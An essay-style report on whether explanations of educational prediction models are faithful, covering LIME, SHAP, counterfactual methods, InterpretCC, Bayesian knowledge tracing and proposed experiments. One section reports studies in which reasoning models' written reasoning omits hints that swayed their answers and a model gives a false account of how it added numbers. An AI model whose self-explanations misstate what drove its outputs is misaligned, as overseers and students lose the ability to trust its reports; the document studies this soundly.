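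The trial would work with Bayesian knowledge tracing because students would see the real reasons for the estimate. With a neural network, the researchers would first have to find out whether the reasons they showed students had anything to do with the estimate.

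## Whether an explanation matches what the model did

An explanation of an opaque model's output may be clear and plausible but wrong. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model did. A student cannot judge faithfulness by reading the explanation, because a false account of why she got an extra problem can sound as sensible as a true one.

Researchers who explain opaque models to teachers and students mostly use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The two most popular methods are LIME and SHAP.

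### How LIME and SHAP arrive at reasons

Both methods change the network's inputs and record how its output changes, without looking inside it. They use the results to score each feature, meaning each fact about the person that the model uses.

LIME fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour around one person. Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting the Explainers*, describe how it works for a network that predicts whether students will pass a course:

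1. Pick the student whose prediction needs explaining.
2. Create artificial students by slightly changing her figures, for example by adding ten minutes of video or taking away a quiz attempt.
3. Get the network's prediction for each artificial student, and give more weight to those who are most like the real one.
4. Fit a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to these predictions.
5. Use the weights in the simple model as the reasons for the prediction.

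SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together, treating the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. For each feature, it calculates how much adding that feature to every combination of the others changes the prediction, then averages those changes.

Suppose early-warning software gives a student a 0.9 chance of failing, based on the facts that she has missed homework (A) and has stopped watching the lecture videos (B). It would predict 0.2 for a student with neither problem, 0.5 for one with only A, and 0.3 for one with only B.

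- If A joins first, it adds 0.3 (from 0.2 to 0.5), and B then adds 0.4 (from 0.5 to 0.9).
- If B joins first, it adds 0.1 (from 0.2 to 0.3), and A then adds 0.6 (from 0.3 to 0.9).

Averaging over the two orders gives A 0.45 and B 0.25. These shares add up to 0.70, the gap between 0.2 and 0.9. The school could truthfully tell her that missed homework accounts for nearly two-thirds of her extra risk.

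She might conclude that catching up on homework would cut her risk by 0.45, but it would cut it by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3. Going back to the videos would cut it by 0.4, not 0.25. Falling behind on homework adds 0.3 to her risk on its own and not watching the videos adds 0.1, but together they add 0.7. SHAP divides the extra 0.3 equally between them. That is a fair way to assign blame, but it is a poor guide to what she should do next because it understates how much fixing either problem would help.

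LIME gives different numbers for the same student. Suppose it fits a weighted sum to her record and the three alternatives, halving a record's weight for each fact that differs from hers. The best fit gives scores of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. If it gives almost no weight to records unlike hers, the scores approach 0.6 and 0.4. All of these calculations are correct, and the person running the software chooses the weighting.

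Explaining a real model involves further choices. With 42 features there are more than four trillion combinations, so the software samples some of them. A trained network also needs a value for every input, so the software can't leave a feature out. KernelSHAP, a common version, replaces the feature's value with one drawn at random from other students' records. This can create a record of a student who spent three hours on videos without opening any, and the explanation then depends partly on how the network responds to students who could not exist.

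### Five methods and five courses

In 2022 Swamy and colleagues measured how much the choice of explanation method matters. For each of five online courses from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, they trained a neural network to predict which students would pass. The networks used 42 features of each student's behaviour in each week, such as time spent on quizzes and the share of videos replayed. Two of the courses covered signal processing, and the others covered geomatics, African cities and microcontrollers. Pass rates ranged from 5% to 45%. The network for the first signal-processing course had a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, which is the average of its accuracy on students who passed and its accuracy on students who failed.

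The researchers then explained the predictions for 100 students in each course with five methods: LIME, two versions of SHAP and two counterfactual methods, CEM and DiCE. CEM looks for changes that must be absent for the prediction to hold, and DiCE looks for small changes that would reverse it. The counterfactual methods took about half an hour per student, so the researchers limited the sample to 500.

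They compared the resulting scores in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two methods rank the features, and is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. Jensen-Shannon distance compares the scores themselves. It is 0 if two methods spread importance identically across the features, and it grows as they diverge.

In all five courses, LIME had low rank correlations with every other method and was the most distant from them. The two versions of SHAP, which do almost the same calculation, had high correlations and small distances, which suggests that the measures were working. DiCE was close to SHAP, but CEM was far from every other method, including DiCE. The amount of disagreement varied by course, and in the microcontroller course all the methods except LIME correlated strongly. But when the researchers plotted the scores for every method and course together,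 the points clustered by method, not by course. The choice of method changed the stated reasons more than the choice of course did, even though the courses had different subjects, students and networks.

A student who wants to know why she is "at risk" may get a different answer from each explanation method. In the first signal-processing course, the methods' top-five lists contained 13 different features in total, where full agreement would have given five and full disagreement 25. On average, LIME put all the importance on the second half of the course, mainly on how students used the videos. CEM also picked out the first week and gave weight to clicks on quiz problems. With the same student record and the same network, a school that used LIME might therefore send her back to the recent lectures, while a school that used CEM might send her to the quizzes. The scores also had no plus or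 minus sign, so they showed that a habit mattered but not whether she had too much or too little of it.

The methods measure different things, so their disagreement does not prove that any of them is unfaithful. SHAP divides a prediction among the model's inputs, while DiCE looks for changes that would reverse it. In the homework example, both could give a correct answer and still rank different habits first. The problem arises when a notice presents one of these answers as *the* reason. Swamy and colleagues urged data scientists to choose a method that suits the task and to keep its biases in mind. A data scientist can follow that advice, but a student doesn't know which method produced her notice. If the school wants to defend a bad flag, it can pick the method whose answer is most convenient, as Bordt and colleagues warned.

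The researchers used the curriculum to check which explanations were right. In the first signal-processing course, week 5 builds on week 4, and week 9 builds on weeks 5 and 6. They trained networks to predict students' results on the assignments for weeks 5 and 9, then checked whether LIME, one version of SHAP and CEM gave importance to the prerequisite weeks. All three partly did for week 5, but for week 9 they mostly pointed to recent behaviour.

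An explanation could fail this test by leaving out the prerequisites and still be faithful. The curriculum shows what students need to know, but the network might have predicted their results without using any of it, especially since its inputs recorded students' habits, not their mastery. Swamy (2025) acknowledges in the doctoral thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* that the model might not have used the prerequisites.

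### Teachers and a deliberately wrong explanation

In the 2023 follow-up, Swamy and colleagues interviewed 26 university-level educators in technical subjects, five of them as a pilot. The other 21 each considered two courses. For each course, they first chose the features they thought best separated students who pass from students who fail. They then saw three explanations of a network's predictions, without knowing where the explanations came from, and said which they agreed with most.

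One explanation came from LIME and another from SHAP. The researchers had spoiled the third on purpose, by taking a counterfactual explanation and switching some signs of passing into signs of failing. The percentages they report correspond to these numbers of people:

| Course | Chose SHAP | Chose LIME | Chose the spoiled explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, taught partly in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
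| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The educators chose the spoiled explanation 12 times out of 42, compared with about 14 times if they had picked at random. Only three of the 21 educators preferred the same method for both of their courses.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that people trusted whichever explanation fitted what they already believed about students. This is plausible, and similar to how some survey participants chose an explanation of a refused loan because it mentioned income. But the study's figures give it limited support. The features that the educators picked beforehand agreed with the explanation they later chose in only 26.49% of cases. Their preferences did change with the course, as one would expect if they were comparing each explanation with their own picture of that course, but the charts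 also differed in other ways.

Teachers know a great deal about why students fail, but they could not judge whether an explanation was faithful because they had not seen inside the network. If the network relied on a habit that doesn't cause students to fail, an accurate explanation would name that habit as the cause of its prediction, and a teacher would have good reason to reject it. A teacher's approval shows that an explanation is plausible, and false explanations are dangerous because people find them plausible.

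An explanation's usefulness is no better a sign that it matches what the model did. Eighteen of the 21 educators thought of at least one way to improve a course after seeing the results, such as spreading problems more evenly or shortening videos. These may have been good ideas, but experienced teachers can come up with good ideas even when the chart in front of them is wrong.

### Building the reasons into the model

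If nobody can tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one, a school could avoid the problem by using a model that needs no separate explanation. For high-stakes decisions, Cynthia Rudin recommends models that are *interpretable by design*, meaning that their structure shows how they reached their output. Examples include Bayesian knowledge tracing and short lists of rules. Rudin argues that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the original model and people could use it instead.

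Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, accept her objection to post-hoc explanations but not her preference for traditional models. They expect people to go on using neural networks, because the networks are capable and easy to use, and so they want networks that are interpretable by design. They set five requirements for explanations that people use in making decisions:

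| Requirement | What it asks for | Where post-hoc methods fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | An explanation within seconds | Some methods take tens of minutes |
| Accurate | A true account of the model's process, or at least a stated level of confidence | Most give no measure of confidence |
| Actionable | Something a person can do in response | Depends on which features the model uses |
| Human-interpretable | Language that people outside computer science understand | Often readable only by data scientists |
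| Consistent | Similar explanations for similar cases | Results can change with a random setting in the software |

A student would care about all five, but only the second concerns whether the explanation is true. An explanation can arrive at once, suggest a remedy, use plain words and stay the same every week, and still be false.

Their main proposal is a family of networks that Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *InterpretCC*, describe in detail. One version chooses a few single features for each person and hides the rest from the part of the network that makes the prediction. Another does the same with groups of features that people have named in advance, and works like this:

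1. Someone sorts the features into groups with names that mean something, such as effort, regularity or proactivity.
2. A small network called a gate takes in the student's record and gives each group a weight. If the weight is below a cutoff, the group gets zero.
3. Each remaining group has its own network, which takes in that group's features and nothing else, and makes a prediction.
4. The software multiplies each prediction by its group's weight and adds up the results.

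Suppose the gate gives regularity a weight of 0.6, effort a weight of 0.4 and everything else zero. If the regularity network puts the student's chance of passing at 0.2 and the effort network puts it at 0.5, the overall prediction is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. The school can tell her that these two groups produced the figure and how much each contributed, without using LIME or SHAP.

The gate takes in all the features, including those in groups that end up with zero weight, so a feature left out of the explanation can still affect the prediction by helping determine which groups count. If this student started replaying videos, the gate might give weight to the group that covers video use, and the prediction for her would change. Swamy and colleagues' claim that such a model supports statements of the form "because and only because" a person fell into certain categories is therefore too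 strong. The cutoff also weakens the claim to consistency, because two students with nearly the same record can fall on opposite sides of it and get explanations that name different groups.

Each group's network is also opaque. The student in the example can learn that regularity counted against her, but not how the regularity network turned weeks of log-in times into 0.2. This is much better than a post-hoc guess at which features mattered, but less complete than the explanation the girl with the fractions can get from Bayesian knowledge tracing, where she can follow each step herself.

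### The price in accuracy

Restricting a network might be expected to make it less accurate. The InterpretCC researchers tested theirs on four online courses, using only the first 40% of each course to predict who would pass. They trained each model three times and report the average balanced accuracy, in per cent:

| Course | Ordinary network | InterpretCC, single features | InterpretCC, groups |
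|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signal processing | 82.8 | 90.8 | 84.9 |
| Geomatics | 73.0 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| HWTS | 73.9 | 82.9 | 78.3 |
| African cities | 74.9 | 77.8 | 72.1 |

The version with single features did significantly better than the ordinary network in two courses and about as well in the others, while using only about 10% of the 45 features for each student. This may be because most features were noise for most students, and the ordinary network had learned some of that noise.

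The last column somewhat overstates how well the groups perform, because it shows only the best of three groupings for each course. The researchers sorted the features by following earlier papers, theories of learning or suggestions from GPT-4. Averaged over the four courses, each method scored between 75% and 78%, against 76% for the ordinary network. The differences could be much larger within a course. In geomatics, groups taken from earlier papers scored 69.6% and groups based on theories of learning scored 81.6%. A school that let teachers choose the groups they found clearest might lose accuracy without knowing it. Swamy and colleagues accept this risk because they think an accurate prediction with a useless explanation isn't worth having.

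Outside education, the version with single features did badly on one task, identifying breast cancer from measurements of cells. It was right 78.2% of the time, against 89.7% for an ordinary network. Grouping the features raised its accuracy to 94.9%. So interpretability by design sometimes lowers accuracy and sometimes raises it, and a developer has to build both kinds of model to find out which.

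Researchers have studied the same question for longer in knowledge tracing. In 2015, Piech and colleagues reported that deep knowledge tracing scored 0.86 on ASSISTments records, against 0.69 for the best earlier result with the Bayesian method. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, which Hooshyar and colleagues also used. A gap that large would be a strong reason to prefer the opaque model.

In 2016, Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer looked for the source of the network's advantage. They extended the Bayesian method with other researchers' published ideas: students can forget, they differ in general ability, and software can infer from the data which exercises share a skill. The extended method predicted about as well as the network, so much of that advantage had come from patterns that people could name and add to the formulas.

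Some extensions make the model harder to explain than others. Forgetting adds one more number for each skill, and it answers the objection of a student who has gone rusty over the summer. Skills discovered by software have no names, so a bar for one would mean little until a teacher looked at the exercises and worked out what they had in common. Newer and larger networks may again do better on very large sets of records. But the original comparison was between a strong network and the most basic Bayesian method, and a school that relied on it would have given up an interpretable model for a gain it could largely have had while keeping one.

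### Whether a student could follow the structure

A researcher may understand a model's structure that a schoolchild would not. In the 2022 study, one of the 42 features was a peak in regularity based on the entropy of the histogram of a student's activity over time. A model could use only that feature and disclose this fully, but few students would learn from the explanation that they should study at the same hour each day.

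InterpretCC showed 56 teachers explanations of predictions about four students and asked them to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. The study compared its two versions, one using single features and one using groups of features, with two older designs that are also interpretable by design. One older design adds up a separate score for every feature, and the other learns its own concepts and describes them by typical examples. Overall satisfaction averaged 3.78 for single features, 3.41 for groups, and 3.20 and 3.38 for the older designs. Teachers rated the single-feature version significantly higher than the older designs for usefulness, trustworthiness, actionability and conciseness, but not for completeness.

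These ratings come from teachers looking at other people's predictions. No students took part, and nobody checked whether the teachers understood the explanations. The researchers also had to heavily rework the explanations from the older designs to make them readable, and they acknowledge that the presentation may have influenced the ratings. The teachers who favoured a spoiled explanation show that people can be satisfied with one that is wrong, so a rating of 3.78 doesn't tell us whether anyone could use the explanation.

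Even Bayesian knowledge tracing can surprise a student, for example because the order of her answers affects the result, but a teacher can answer her questions by working through the formulas. With an opaque model, the teacher has no such calculation to check.

### When a language model gives the reasons

One project in Swamy's thesis uses a language model to rewrite the output of methods such as SHAP as feedback that students can act on, and 114 university students judged the results. This could make explanations easier to read, but it doesn't make them more faithful to what the network did. It also adds another source of error, because SHAP may misrepresent the network and the language model may then misrepresent SHAP's output.

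A language model can also explain itself, for instance when a student asks a chatbot why it marked her essay down. Afroogh and colleagues call this self-explanation. The model produces the explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation need not match the calculation behind the mark.

In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark from the user. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so a reader would usually have missed a cause that the researchers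 knew about. Both models are now well behind the best, and later ones may do better or worse.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, another Anthropic study from the same year, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the sum, another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. That answer explains addition well, but it was a false account of the model's own process.

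People can easily confuse an AI tutor's explanations of a subject with its explanations of its own decisions. Its lesson on adding fractions can be correct however the model arrived at it, but its account of why a student needs more practice deserves much less trust, even if it is just as fluent.

A school could run the hint experiment on its own essay grader by submitting the same essay twice, the second time with a note that an earlier teacher had given it a low mark. If the grade falls and the explanation mentions only paragraph structure, the school knows that the explanation left out something that affected the grade. The school can run this test without access to the model's workings, but it can only detect influences that somebody thought to try.

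### Giving up on explanation

Afroogh and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanation is a mistaken project, and that researchers who try to repair it may only add to the confusion. Their main argument starts from the premise that an explanation of an opaque model relies on a second, simpler account of it. If that account matches the model completely, the model was interpretable all along and needed no separate explanation. If it doesn't match completely, it is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Rudin reasons similarly but wants interpretable models instead. Afroogh and colleagues leave such models out of their paper's scope and want experts to test and certify opaque ones.

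They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence that can come from familiarity or from believing one understands a system, from reliance, which means depending on a system because it performs well. Explanations are meant to build trust, but in their view people need reliance. They would still have specialists study the insides of models, as the Anthropic researchers did with 36 + 59, but as technical research, not to give the public reasons.

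They also cite a study by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most offered little to help people understand the AI. The most helpful kind, which let people interact with the system and adapt it, was also the rarest. That finding fits the tradition of open learner models, in which students could question and challenge a tutor's estimate, better than it fits an argument for giving up on explanations to users.

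The dilemma is less decisive than it looks, because an explanation can be right about one person without matching the model everywhere. "Three right in a row will finish the section" leaves out nearly all of Bayesian knowledge tracing, but it is exactly true for the girl at 37%. Similarly, a simple account of a neural network could be accurate for one student and others like her. It would be incomplete, but a person could still act on it safely if somebody had measured how often it was right. The dilemma is strongest against explanations whose faithfulness nobody has measured, which include most of those that schools could buy or build today.

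### A test with a known answer

Of the several existing tests of faithfulness, Swamy and colleagues most trust one that removes the features listed as important in an explanation and measures how much the prediction changes. If it barely changes, that suggests the explanation was wrong about those features. But the test can mislead when features overlap. If the software deletes a student's time on quizzes but keeps her 50 quiz clicks, the network can recover much of the missing information from the clicks, so quiz time will seem unimportant even if it mattered to the original prediction.

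Another approach starts with a model whose reasoning is already known. In 2022, Swamy and colleagues suggested applying their methods to simple, transparent models as a next step. InterpretCC did something similar with artificial data in which known features, out of 20, determined the right answer. Its single-feature version picked out the relevant features with 94.8% accuracy, but the older designs came close, and most of the differences could be due to chance. The comparison did not include LIME or SHAP. As with the course prerequisites, knowing which features determined the right answer did not show what each network had learned from the data.

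Bayesian knowledge tracing would be a better model to test explanations on, because anyone can check what it did. The girl who started at 0.40 got one problem right and the next one wrong, and ended at 0.37. If leaving out an answer means that she never tried that problem, the Shapley calculation gives +0.29 for the right answer and −0.32 for the mistake. These values correctly add up to her fall of 0.03 and show that the mistake counted for slightly more. They don't show her that the order of her answers mattered, or that three more right answers would finish the section. SHAP would pass a test that checked only whether the numbers add up, even though she couldn't use them to work out what the tutor will do next.

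Answering the second question would settle more of the dispute. Researchers could show people a prediction with its explanation, change something in the student's record, and ask them what the model will now predict. In the homework example, someone who relied on the SHAP shares would expect the risk to fall from 0.9 to 0.45 once the student caught up, but the model would give 0.3. The smaller such errors are across many students and changes, the better the explanation describes the model.

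The researchers would need to have both people and a computer program use each explanation to predict the model's outcomes, with the program applying the explanation literally. If the program predicts badly, the explanation is unfaithful, however much people like it. If the program predicts well but people don't, the explanation is faithful but too hard to follow. Satisfaction ratings cannot distinguish these two failures, which need different remedies.

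Students, teachers and parents would each see one of four things: an opaque model's prediction with its error rate, the same prediction with a post-hoc explanation, the same prediction with a deliberately spoiled explanation, or an interpretable model's prediction with its real reasons. The researchers would have to train both models on the same records so that they could also compare accuracy.

If people who saw the interpretable model's reasons predicted its outcomes much better than the others predicted the opaque model's, and the two models were equally accurate, a school would have no good reason to choose the opaque model. If the post-hoc explanation did as well as the real reasons and clearly better than the spoiled one, Rudin's objection would be much weaker for that model. If none of the explanations helped people more than knowing the error rate did, Afroogh and colleagues would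 be right to put the effort into testing and certification.

The altered records would have to describe students who could exist, or the experiment would repeat the earlier mistake of describing a student who watched three hours of video without opening any. The researchers could avoid most of this problem by searching the records for pairs of real students who differ in one habit and little else. But a single course of 452 students would supply few such pairs, because there are 42 habits a week to match.
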